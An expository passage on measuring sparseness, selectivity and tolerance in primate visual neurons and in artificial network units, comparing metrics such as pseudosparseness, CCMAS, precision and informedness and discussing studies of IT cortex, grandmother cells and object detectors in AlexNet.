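A more direct check is whether different inputs activate different units. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* measures this with the pseudosparseness index, which is the average correlation between the population responses to each pair of stimuli. Each population response is one column of the response table. The researchers applied Fisher's z transformation to the correlations before averaging them, which reduces the influence of skew. The index is 0 if each stimulus activates a different random set of neurons, and 1 if the pattern across neurons is always the same.

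In the earlier table with one live unit and three dead ones, all the columns are identical, so every correlation is 1. In the table where each input activates its own unit, every correlation is −0.33. It is this far below 0 only because there are so few units, and with 1,000 units it would be −0.001.

The researchers simulated 100 neurons and 10,000 stimuli to show why sparseness alone is not enough. In one version, each stimulus activated a different random set of neurons, while in the other, every stimulus produced the same pattern. Both versions drew activations from the same distribution and had a kurtosis of 1.705, but the pseudosparseness index was 0 in the first and 1 in the second. No index computed separately for each stimulus could distinguish them.

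They then reanalysed 12 data sets from macaques, or 15 counting subsets, covering seven areas in all four lobes of the cortex. The index ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. For the 66 V1 neurons mentioned above, it was 0.782 with striped patterns and 0.778 with natural images. The neurons' average responses to the two kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.987, so those most active for stripes were also the most active for natural images. Across the 15 data sets, kurtosis and pseudosparseness correlated at 0.44. Some earlier reports of sparse coding may therefore partly reflect neurons that are consistently more active than others.

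The researchers also argue that high pseudosparseness means the population carries less information about the stimulus. This is true in their extreme case, where every stimulus gets exactly the same response, but not in general, because correlation ignores overall scale. In the two-by-two table above, the columns are perfectly correlated, but the second input is easy to recognise because it drives both units twice as strongly as the first.

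Differences in baseline activity can also raise the index without any change in tuning. The researchers built a second model from neurons with overlapping tuning curves and gave each one a random baseline. The index fell from 0.737 to 0.328 when they removed the variation between baselines. Using a wider range of stimuli lowered it further, because the added stimuli activated neurons that had stayed quiet throughout the narrower range. The index also varied with the stimuli in real data from the lateral intraparietal area, which is involved in spatial vision. It was 0.978 for eight shapes and 0.593 for eight locations.

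A high index thus calls for caution in interpreting population sparseness. The next step is to find the responsible units by looking at each unit's mean and firing frequency. Some latents in sparse autoencoders, for example, are active on a large share of inputs. Pseudosparseness should be calculated from the raw activations, because dividing each unit by its mean, or subtracting the mean, pushes the index artificially towards 0. Normalised sparseness should be calculated separately afterwards.

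### Silent units

Adding units that never fire makes a population look sparser. If 10 of 100 units are equally active on an input and the rest are silent, S is 0.909. Adding another 900 silent units raises S to 0.991, although the original units' activity is unchanged.

Brain recordings usually have the opposite problem, because electrodes detect neurons by their impulses and miss the ones that stay silent. The review *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* explains that researchers used to move an electrode through the cortex until they found a vigorously firing neuron, which biased their samples towards fast-firing cells. Silent cells may make up as much as 90 per cent of the total. *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (2015) found that assuming ten silent cells for every recorded one made the estimated code considerably sparser in the human medial temporal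 lobe, a region involved in memory.

*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) suggests a simple correction, which is to multiply the number of detected cells with no response above threshold by about K, where K is the ratio of the true number of cells to the number detected. However, K is not known precisely. Lehky and colleagues expected to have missed few silent cells, because their distribution of lifetime kurtosis had a single peak and no upturn at the high end. This evidence is indirect, since a separate group of completely silent cells need not produce an upturn among the recorded ones.

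Every unit in an artificial network can be measured, but training may already have replaced the quietest ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes 35 small language models in which only a fixed number of the most active neurons in each layer can stay on for any input. Every 1,000 steps, training resets any neuron that fires less often than five times in a million, so the finished models have fewer near-silent neurons than they would without the resets. A good report includes the number of silent units, what happened to them, and population sparseness both with and without them.

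### Arbitrary thresholds

In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) avoided much of the bias towards active cells by using a glass electrode that detects neurons on contact. They recorded from 145 neurons in awake rats while playing tones, sweeps, bursts of noise and natural sounds. In any 50-millisecond window, fewer than 5 per cent of neurons raised their firing by more than 20 impulses per second.

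This is surprising because neurons in this area typically respond to a broad range of frequencies, so one might expect a single tone to activate many of them. The sparseness in this study had other causes. Half of the neurons showed no detectable response to any of the simple sounds, many responses were brief, and only about a quarter of the statistically significant responses exceeded 20 impulses per second. A sparse population response is therefore not evidence that the units are narrowly tuned.

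Hromádka and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold of 20 impulses per second, or one extra impulse in a 50-millisecond window, is arbitrary. Other researchers have used 50 impulses per second. If we count every statistically significant increase instead, about 10 per cent of neurons are active. Reporting the fraction active at several thresholds shows how much the result depends on this choice.

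For artificial units, zero is a meaningful threshold only if many activations are exactly zero. *CSP-Atlas* (2026) studies a transformer whose design makes most neurons output exactly zero on any given input. It contrasts this with standard transformers that use GELU or SwiGLU activation functions. Their activations are spread continuously, so there is no natural boundary between active and inactive.

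The span of text also affects whether a unit counts as active, so two sparsity figures are comparable only if they use the same span. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) measures sparsity over single tokens, whole sequences and batches of sequences, which can give very different figures. For example, suppose a neuron fires on 1 per cent of tokens, independently each time. If we count it as active on a sequence when it fires at least once, it will be active on 63 per cent of 100-token sequences.

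### Negative activations

A value of S above 1 is a clear sign that the table contains negative numbers. A common fix is to set them to zero. *Distinct inhibitory neurons differently shape neuronal codes for sound intensity* does this after subtracting the baseline and excludes neurons with no positive response.

This works if decreases in activity are only noise around the baseline, but they often aren't. Of the 659 neurons for which Lehky and colleagues had baseline rates, 78 produced large decreases more often than large increases. Setting negative values to zero would remove much of what these neurons signal and might drop some of them from the analysis. Giving positive and negative activations separate rows, as described earlier, keeps both.

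### Image networks and transformers

In 2016, two studies repeated Lehky and colleagues' analysis on image classifiers. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* examined the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. Population kurtosis was similar to that of the monkey neurons, but lifetime kurtosis was higher than population kurtosis, the reverse of the order in cortex. This happened because some units were active very rarely, while the rest were active less sparsely than average.

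Dong and Hu measured every unit in the last seven layers of their version of VGG, not only those with the highest peaks, and found the same reversal in most cases. How units were selected therefore can't fully explain the reversal.

But the reversal depends on normalisation. When Dong and Hu divided each unit's activations by its mean, population kurtosis rose well above lifetime kurtosis in most cases, as in the cortex. They suspect noise, but a likelier cause, which they mention elsewhere, is that dividing by a very small mean produces a huge number. A unit that is active on only one image in 10,000 would have a normalised activation of 10,000 on that image, enough to dominate the population response. With a different measure, based only on the largest responses, population values mostly stayed below lifetime values even after normalisation. The 2016 results are therefore weak evidence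 for a general difference between brains and networks. Both networks also predate the transformers that now dominate the field.

No published study seems to compute both lifetime and population sparseness for the same transformer units. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) comes closest. It counts how often each neuron fires and what share of neurons each input sequence activates. Larger models activated a smaller share on average. In one model, more than a quarter of the neurons fired at least once but no more than 5 per cent of the maximum number of times. The study counted dead neurons separately. But an average share of active neurons doesn't show whether different sequences activate different neurons. Testing that would require correlating the population responses, as in the macaque study.

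## Separating tuning breadth from tolerance

Lifetime sparseness reflects how many of the tested inputs activate a unit. That number is lower for units that require a more specific combination of features and higher for units that respond to their combination at many positions and sizes.

The effects of narrower tuning and greater tolerance on sparseness can almost cancel. Suppose each feature has a 10 per cent chance of appearing at any given place in an image, independently of other features and places. A unit that needs one feature at one place responds to 10 per cent of images. A unit that needs two features together at one place responds to only 1 per cent. But if that unit accepts the pair at any of ten places, it responds to 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of images, or 9.6 per cent. It is then about as sparse as the one-feature unit, although it detects something much more specific.

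Requiring several features at once works like a logical AND, and accepting a feature at any of several places works like a logical OR. Complex cells in V1 are an example of OR. They probably combine signals from simpler cells that prefer stripes of the same angle and width but with the light and dark bands in different positions. According to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, complex cells respond to a large fraction of natural stimuli.

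### Equal breadth in two brain areas

V4 is an intermediate area of the visual pathway that sends signals to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), the later area where Lehky and colleagues recorded. IT neurons respond to many different objects, even though popular accounts describe neurons along this pathway as increasingly selective for particular objects. DiCarlo and Rust (2012) investigated this apparent contradiction in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness* by comparing V4 and IT neurons in rhesus macaques. They measured the neurons' breadth of response to natural images, selectivity for combinations of features, and tolerance to changes such as shifting and resizing.

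IT neurons were more selective than V4 neurons for combinations of features, and also more tolerant, but the average tuning breadth was nearly the same in both areas. In each area, the average neuron responded at more than half of its peak rate to about 10 per cent of natural images.

In an earlier study of the same two areas, Rust and DiCarlo (2010) tested whether neurons need a combination of features by scrambling images, which keeps many of the local features but breaks up their arrangement. A unit that needs only a patch of fur should respond about equally to an intact dog and a scrambled one, whereas a unit that needs fur, ears and a snout in the right places should respond much less to the scrambled dog. The same study traced IT's greater tolerance to two differences in single neurons. IT neurons were less sensitive to changes in an object's position or size, for instance because they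 responded over a larger part of the visual field, and they kept a more stable order of preference among objects within that region.

DiCarlo and Rust found that, within both V4 and IT, sparser neurons were more selective for combinations and less tolerant. This fits the idea that selectivity and tolerance have offsetting effects on sparseness. They also conclude that the brain balances the two properties to maintain sparseness at each stage. That is harder to establish from two areas, because similar average sparseness in both doesn't show that anything regulates it.

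V4 and IT have similar lifetime sparseness, but according to the review *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012), IT populations support object identification and categorisation better than populations in earlier areas. A weighted sum of the responses of a few hundred IT neurons is enough to identify objects, even after moderate changes in position, size and background. Two layers of an artificial network could likewise have equal sparseness but encode very different things.

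### Whether sparser neurons are less tolerant

The averages don't show whether a single neuron can be both very selective and very tolerant. In *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex* (2007), Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues tested this in 94 IT neurons from two monkeys. They computed S for each neuron over 213 pictures, mostly of everyday objects. They call S "object selectivity", but it is lifetime sparseness. They then took an object that drove the neuron strongly and measured how much of the response remained when they moved the object, resized it, lowered its contrast or placed a second object nearby.

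Lifetime sparseness ranged from 0.05 to 0.94 and correlated negatively with all four kinds of tolerance, with coefficients between −0.3 and −0.46. Excitatory neurons in the bottom third of the sparseness range responded over a region more than twice as wide as those in the top third. Adding a second object hardly affected the responses of neurons in the bottom third, but it lowered the responses of those in the top third to about the average of their responses to the two objects alone.

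Pictures of different objects also differ in area and contrast, which could distort a comparison of tuning breadth with tolerance to size or contrast. Zoccolan and colleagues therefore tested 49 of the neurons on series of five shapes that changed gradually from one object into another, such as from one car into another. Neurons with sharper tuning along these series were again less tolerant.

A simple model suggests why sparser neurons are less tolerant. Suppose a neuron fires strongly only when all of its inputs are close to their preferred values. Adding inputs makes the neuron sparser, because fewer images bring all of them close to those values. It also makes the neuron less tolerant, because moving or resizing the object is more likely to push at least one input away from its preferred value. Zoccolan and colleagues found the same trade-off in a larger model of the visual system, even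 though that model included OR-like steps that build tolerance to position and size.

Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They recorded from 99 IT neurons in two monkeys, using eight silhouettes that included a camel, a lamp and a jeep. Each silhouette appeared at four sizes, four positions and four orientations. They then measured tolerance in two ways.

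- **Absolute tolerance** is how little the strength of the response changes. For one shape shown at several sizes, it is 1 − (Rmax − Rmin)/(Rmax + Rmin), where Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest responses. The researchers averaged this over the eight shapes. A score of 1 means that size makes no difference.
- **Relative tolerance** is how well the neuron keeps its preferences among shapes. It is the correlation between the responses to the eight shapes at one size and at another, averaged over all pairs of sizes. A score of 1 means that the pattern of preferences stays the same, even if every response gets weaker.

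The table shows how each measure correlated with lifetime sparseness across neurons.

| Change to the shape | Absolute tolerance | Relative tolerance | Relative tolerance, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.81 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Position | −0.77 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Orientation | −0.85 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Sparser neurons thus changed their firing more when a shape changed size, but their shape preferences were more consistent. Both results come from the same neurons, so the disagreement with Zoccolan and colleagues, who had focused on absolute tolerance, is mainly about definitions.

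Recordings by DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003) show how far the two measures can diverge. When they moved objects within 1.5 degrees of the centre of gaze, the median IT neuron's response fell by about 60 per cent, but the order of each neuron's preferences hardly changed.

### Why the definitions give opposite answers

The following example has two units, each tested on three shapes at two sizes. The sharp unit's responses are the squares of the broad unit's.

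| Unit | Responses at preferred size | Responses at other size | S over shapes | Absolute tolerance | Relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 8, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Sharp | 64, 16, 4 | 16, 4, 1 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 1 |

Squaring exaggerates every difference between responses, whether it comes from shape or size. The sharp unit is therefore sparser and has lower absolute tolerance, but both units have the same shape preferences at both sizes.

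Zhivago and Arun argue that real neurons vary in this way, with some sharply tuned to everything and others broadly tuned. Sparseness over the eight shapes correlated at 0.76 with sparseness over sizes. In a separate test of 28 neurons, sparseness over 80 shapes correlated at 0.68 with sparseness over 480 textures. If sharpness is a general property of a neuron, sparseness and absolute tolerance will almost inevitably be negatively correlated, so the correlation doesn't show a trade-off between selectivity and tolerance.

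Baseline firing also contributes to the correlation, because a high background rate both raises absolute tolerance and lowers S. When Zhivago and Arun subtracted it, the correlation between sparseness and absolute size tolerance weakened from −0.81 to −0.46. Zoccolan and colleagues made a similar correction and found that their correlations hardly changed, so baseline firing can't explain the whole effect.

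The positive correlation with relative tolerance needs a different explanation, because both units in the example score 1. Noise explains part of the correlation. A sharply tuned neuron has a wider range of responses, so random variation between trials is less likely to change its measured preferences. Zhivago and Arun adjusted for this by dividing each neuron's relative tolerance by the consistency of its responses between odd and even trials. The correlation for size then fell to 0.31, so sparseness accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in size tolerance between neurons.

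Zoccolan and colleagues also made a rough check of relative tolerance by counting how often a change in position or size made a neuron respond more to a weakly effective object than to a strongly effective one. Changes in position did this in 15 per cent of cases for the sparsest neurons and 7 per cent for the least sparse, while changes in size did it in 0 and 4 per cent. The position result seems to conflict with that of Zhivago and Arun, but the reversals were small and probably occurred where both responses were already close to zero. Zoccolan and colleagues moved objects across 12 degrees of the visual field, compared with 4.5 degrees in the later study, and a larger shift is more likely to reduce a neuron's responses to zero, which removes any preference between objects.

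The choice of definition depends on how the activations will be used. Zoccolan and colleagues point out that a neuron with high absolute tolerance could support recognition directly, whereas one with only relative tolerance would need further processing. DiCarlo and colleagues argue that relative tolerance is enough in a population, because later neurons can combine many responses. Someone who labels an artificial unit "dog" and compares its activation with a fixed threshold needs absolute tolerance. Otherwise the activation for a small dog may fall below the threshold, even if the unit still responds more to dogs than to other objects.

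### Specific features and rare features

Neither experiment fully settles whether needing a more specific combination of features makes a neuron less tolerant, because both measure selectivity with lifetime sparseness, which itself depends partly on tolerance. Even if all the objects appear at the same place on the screen, their edges and corners fall at different places within the pictures. A neuron that responds to its preferred corner anywhere will therefore respond to more of the objects.

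Sharpee, Kouh and Reynolds (2013), in *Trade-off between curvature tuning and position invariance in visual area V4*, avoided this problem by estimating what each neuron responds to. They recorded each V4 neuron's responses to an average of about 30,000 film frames, and fitted a model that finds both the neuron's preferred features and the range of positions at which it responds to them. In 38 neurons, the preferred features could be described as more or less curved contours. Neurons that preferred tighter curves responded to them over a smaller range of positions. The researchers ran the same analysis on simulated neurons in which curvature and tolerance were unrelated and found no correlation, so the method doesn't seem to create the trade-off. However, the sample is small and curvature is only one kind of feature combination.

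The less tolerant neurons also responded more sparsely to the films. Sparseness had no detectable relationship with firing threshold, even though the less tolerant neurons had higher thresholds and a neuron that is hard to activate should respond to fewer images and at fewer positions. Sharpee and colleagues suggest that the less tolerant neurons responded more sparsely partly because tight curves are rare in natural scenes.

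### Grandmother cells

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to a single person or thing, such as one's grandmother, from any view and in any setting. It would be extremely selective and extremely tolerant. Zoccolan and colleagues trace the idea to Lettvin and Konorski, and note that recordings from the human medial temporal lobe revived it in 2005. Some neurons there responded only to specific objects, regardless of size, pose or surroundings. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended grandmother cells as biologically plausible in 2009, and Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman disputed his argument in 2010.

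Researchers can test only a tiny share of the objects a person or monkey can recognise, so a neuron that responds to only one tested object may respond to many untested ones. Suppose a neuron responds to one of 213 tested objects. If it responds to 1 per cent of all objects, there is a 12 per cent chance that none of the other 212 will activate it. DiCarlo and colleagues estimate that people can distinguish tens of thousands of objects. If the total were 20,000, 1 per cent would be 200 objects.

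A larger test set narrows the range of plausible response rates but still leaves some uncertainty. If a neuron responds to one of 1,000 objects, a true rate of 1 per cent is very unlikely. A rate of 0.1 per cent remains quite plausible, because at that rate there is a 37 per cent chance that the other 999 objects produce no response. That neuron would still respond to about 20 of 20,000 objects. These calculations assume that the test objects are a random sample. If the researcher leaves out the objects most similar to the preferred one, even a very large set may miss other responses.

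Low tolerance can also make a neuron look like a grandmother cell. If each object appears in only one photograph, a neuron that responds to an ordinary contour only at one exact position may respond to a single photograph. Moving the object slightly, or replacing it with another that has a similar contour in the same position, would reveal the mistake.

DiCarlo and colleagues argue that IT neurons are not grandmother cells, because most respond to many objects and the most selective ones are the least tolerant to changes in position, size, contrast and surrounding objects. Zhivago and Arun found that sparse neurons keep their preferences better, but that doesn't make them grandmother cells, since a grandmother cell has to keep responding to the grandmother when she is far away. However, the correlations between selectivity and tolerance, −0.3 to −0.46, allow for exceptions, and 94 neurons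 are a very small sample of IT. The argument is also weaker for the medial temporal lobe, where the human recordings took place.

### Measuring selectivity and tolerance separately

The solution is to vary an input's content separately from its nuisance properties, which are the properties that shouldn't matter. Position and size are typical nuisance properties for a unit that might detect objects. For a unit in a language model, they could include a sentence's wording or its place in a passage.

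In the example below, two units respond to three objects at three positions.

| | Object unit: left | Object unit: centre | Object unit: right | Place unit: left | Place unit: centre | Place unit: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit is active on three of the nine inputs, so both have a lifetime sparseness of 0.75, and this measure can't distinguish them.

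1. Show every object at every position. If each object appears at only one position, we can't tell which of the two properties matters to the unit.
2. Find the position at which the unit responds most strongly, and compute S over the objects at that position. This measures selectivity for objects.
3. Find the object that activates the unit most strongly, and compute its absolute tolerance over the positions.

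| Unit | Lifetime S over all nine inputs | S over objects | Absolute tolerance to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object unit | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Place unit | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Relative tolerance is useful because it can distinguish units that have the same selectivity and absolute tolerance. A third unit might respond to the dog on the left, the teapot in the centre and the bicycle on the right. It also has a lifetime sparseness of 0.75. At any one position it looks perfectly selective, with an S of 1 over objects, and its absolute tolerance is 0. A unit that responds only to the dog on the left would have the same two scores. But the third unit prefers a different object at each position, which gives it a relative tolerance of −0.5. The dog-only unit's relative tolerance is undefined, because its responses at the other positions are all zero and no correlation can be computed. A report should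 state how many comparisons were undefined rather than count them as zero.

It is best to choose the preferred object and position with one set of data and compute the scores with another. Otherwise a chance peak in the activations can make the unit look more selective and less tolerant than it is. Zoccolan and colleagues divided repeated presentations of the same object into independent sets. An artificial unit usually gives the same activation each time it receives the same input, so repetition won't help, but different photographs of each object can be divided instead.

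Reports should give the range of changes tested alongside the scores, since a unit may tolerate a shift of a few pixels but not one across half the image. They should also state which property is treated as the nuisance. If the question is whether a unit detects things on the left, object identity becomes the nuisance property, and the place unit is perfectly selective and perfectly tolerant.

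## Measuring selectivity for labelled classes

Few datasets show every object at every position. Researchers more often have a large collection of inputs with one label each, such as ImageNet, whose best-known version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They can use the labels to measure how well a unit's activation separates one class from all the others. There are many ways to do this, and Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the image networks built from channels.) They found that different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same unit. Some measures give high scores to almost any unit that rarely fires.

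### The measures

A unit counts as firing on an image when its activation is above a chosen threshold. For a given class A, an image in A is a hit if the unit fires and a miss if it doesn't. An image outside A is a false alarm if the unit fires and a correct rejection if it doesn't. Four measures can be calculated from these counts alone.

- **Recall** is the share of class A that makes the unit fire: hits / (hits + misses).
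- **Specificity** is the share of all other images that leave the unit silent: correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms).
- **Precision** is the share of the unit's firings that are correct: hits / (hits + false alarms). A common version counts only the 60 images that activate the unit most. Bolei Zhou and colleagues, who used it in 2015, asked people what those images had in common, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75 per cent of the images fitted the answer.
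- **Informedness** is recall + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that fires equally often inside and outside A. Maximum informedness is the highest value over all classes and thresholds.

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, is the name that Gale and colleagues give to the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues. It needs no threshold:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

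Here μ_A and μ_other are the unit's mean activations over class A, usually the class with the highest mean, and over all other images.

Localist selectivity is all or nothing. A unit is localist for class A if every image in A activates it more than any image outside A does. A graded version, called recall with perfect precision, is the share of images in A that activate the unit more than any image outside A does.

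Network Dissection compares where a channel of an image network is active with where a concept appears in the image, using 60,000 images with pixel-by-pixel labels for over a thousand concepts. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them. A channel counts as a detector for the concept if it scores above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two areas of equal size pass it if they share about 8 per cent of their pixels.

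### How rare firing inflates CCMAS

Suppose a test set has 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each. A unit has activation 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. It fires on 10 per cent of the images in class A and 0.1 per cent of all other images. Its mean activation is 0.1 for class A and 0.001 for the other images, so CCMAS is 0.099/0.101, or 0.98. This score is almost perfect even though the unit misses 900 of the 1,000 images in A. It also fires on 999 images from other classes, so only 100 of its 1,099 firings are correct.

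CCMAS depends only on the ratio of the two means. Rare firing keeps both means small, so their ratio can be extreme even if they differ very little. The table compares this unit with two others that have the same CCMAS. The steady unit fires on every image in A and on 1 per cent of the others. The random unit fires on ten random images, which almost always come from ten different classes, and A is any one of those classes.

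| Measure | Example unit | Steady unit | Random unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCMAS | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Recall | 10% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99% | 99.999% |
| Precision over all firings | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| Informedness | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The random unit's activity is unrelated to class. It scores well because CCMAS uses whichever of the 1,000 classes has the highest mean activation, and a single firing is enough to give one class a mean about 100 times that of the rest.

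The steady unit shows that high informedness doesn't guarantee high precision. It detects every image in A and gives false alarms on only 1 per cent of the other images, but A is so rare that the false alarms outnumber the hits by ten to one.

CCMAS can also be too low. Gale and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more to every image in one class. All of its strongest responses are to that class, so its precision is 1, but its CCMAS is only 0.06.

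### Object detectors in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues tested the measures on AlexNet, a 2012 network. They ran the ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded the activations of randomly chosen units in the last convolutional layer (conv5) and the two layers after it (fc6 and fc7). The precision values in the table are based on the 100 images that activated each unit most strongly.

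| Layer | Units tested | Mean CCMAS | Highest CCMAS (same unit's precision) | Highest precision (same unit's CCMAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 233 of 256 | 0.49 | 0.75 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.55) |
| fc6 | 2,738 of 4,096 | 0.84 | 0.93 (0.01) | 0.95 (0.92) |
| fc7 | 2,239 of 4,096 | 0.85 | 0.94 (0.11) | 0.97 (0.90) |

In each layer, the unit with the highest CCMAS had very low precision. In fc7, 1,487 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 on their 60 strongest images. Across all units, CCMAS and precision correlated at 0.38. Maximum informedness correlated at only 0.15 with precision and 0.14 with CCMAS.

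A unit could have a high CCMAS for more than one class. In fc7, the average was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14 per cent.

The clearest example is a unit in fc6 that looks like a detector of monarch butterflies. Its CCMAS is 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activate it most strongly show monarchs, so it easily passes the 75 per cent test. But those 59 are less than 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs in the data, and 72 monarchs don't activate the unit at all. A lower threshold would include more monarchs, but also many more images of other things. The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of the images above the corresponding threshold don't show monarchs.

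No unit was localist. The highest recall with perfect precision was 0.08, for a unit in fc7 that also preferred monarchs.

The highest maximum informedness was 0.91, for another monarch unit. Gale and colleagues give its false-alarm rate as above 99 per cent, by which they mean the share of its firings that are to images of other classes. The term usually means 1 − specificity, which can't exceed 9 per cent for this unit. Their figure seems slightly too high, since an informedness of 0.91 with 1,241 monarchs among 721,536 images allows at most about 98 per cent. Still, at the threshold that maximises informedness, nearly all of the unit's firings are to images that aren't monarchs.

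A unit like this would mislead someone who reads each firing as "butterfly", but it could still be useful to later layers, which combine it with many other units. Gale and colleagues suggest a moderate standard, that an object detector should, at some threshold, fire for most of the class and be right more often than wrong. They conclude that none of the AlexNet units they tested is an object detector, even though they left out misclassified photographs, which, if anything, probably made the units look better.

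For each unit, they also generated 100 images that strongly activate it and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of volunteers agreed that the images did for 4.3 per cent of units in conv5, 3.1 per cent in fc6 and 59.3 per cent in the output layer, where training assigns each unit a class. When volunteers agreed on an object, it matched the class of the photograph that most activated the unit in only 34 per cent of cases for conv5 and 23 per cent for fc6.

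### Bus detectors

Network Dissection identified bus detectors in two newer image classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Gale and colleagues tested 49 of these units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed buses. Of the 100 images that activated the best unit most strongly, 58 showed buses, far more than the 0.3 per cent expected by chance, but the other 42 did not.

For several units, none of the 100 images that activated them most strongly showed a bus. One of these units had the highest overlap score for buses in its version of GoogLeNet, at 0.11. It had a CCMAS of 0.52 and was active on 99 per cent of the bus photographs, but also on 82 per cent of the others.

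The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection, which checks whether a channel is active at the right place in an image. Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so a street scene with a bus in the background may count as a false alarm. This could explain some of the errors, but is unlikely to explain why a bus detector has no labelled buses among the 100 images that activate it most strongly.

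### Choosing a measure

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures with two checks, each starting from a label that fits a unit. In one, they deleted half of the positive labels at random, which makes the label too narrow. In the other, they added as many wrong positive labels as there were right ones, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score after either change, and they required this for more than 90 per cent of units.

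Only five measures passed both checks:

- the correlation between the unit's activations and the labels
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the means
- IoU
- F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows precision at each level of recall as the threshold falls

Most of the failures came from rare concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's firing as the truth and the label as the prediction, so what they call recall is precision in the usual sense used here, and vice versa.

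Informedness fails too, because it rises and falls with the average of recall and specificity. Oikarinen and colleagues call this average inverse balanced accuracy, and it failed the check with deleted labels. For example, a unit might fire on all 1,000 images of a class and on none of the other 999,000. Deleting half of the class's labels leaves recall at 100 per cent and lowers specificity only to 99.95 per cent, although half of the unit's firings now count as wrong.

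CCMAS was not among the 18 measures, but its formula shows that it would do badly. For the same perfect unit, deleting half of the labels lowers CCMAS only from 1 to 0.999. Adding 1,000 wrong labels doesn't change it, because the unit still never fires outside the labelled class. A perfect dog unit would therefore score 1 for both "dog" and "animal".

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units with known concepts, such as those in a network's output layer. Correlation was best at matching units to the right concepts. It also distinguishes the three units in the earlier table, which all have a CCMAS of 0.98. It is 0.09 for the example unit, 0.30 for the steady unit and 0.01 for the random unit.

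*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), a study of language models, uses this better kind of measure. It ranks sentences by how strongly they activate a neuron and computes the ranking's average precision, a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. This uses the whole range of activations and doesn't require a threshold.

Other recent measures still need protection against rare firing. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, looked for class-specific neurons in a model of sound. They divide a neuron's firing frequency in each class by the sum over all classes to get a share p, then compute the entropy, −Σ p log p. The entropy is low when a few classes account for most of the total. For 1,000 classes, the maximum is 6.9. The random unit in the table would have an entropy of 2.3 and the steady unit 6.6, so the random unit would look much more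 specific. Kawamura and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding the least active neurons and requiring a high firing frequency in the preferred class.

Researchers also continue to use CCMAS. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) applies it to image networks trained without labels, using labels only for the measurement. *Feature contamination* (2024) adapts it for activations that can be negative by comparing the best class with the mean over all classes and taking absolute values in the denominator. This keeps the score from exceeding 1, but gives a score of almost exactly 1 to any unit whose best class has a positive mean and whose overall mean is negative, unless both are close to zero.

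### Whether networks need class-selective units

A unit can be highly selective for a class while contributing little to the network's output. Morcos and colleagues tested this by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring how much the network's performance dropped. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the drop hardly correlated with the unit's CCMAS (0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to hurt performance less. Most of this effect came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

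However, if several units do the same job, removing any one of them has little effect even when the job is essential. Removing single units also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by controlling selectivity during training. Training normally adjusts a network to minimise a classification loss. They used this instead:

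loss = classification loss − α × mean CCMAS

The mean is over the units in each layer and then over layers, excluding the output layer. A negative α penalises class selectivity and a positive α rewards it. CCMAS suits this purpose because it changes smoothly with the network's weights, whereas precision on the strongest images does not.

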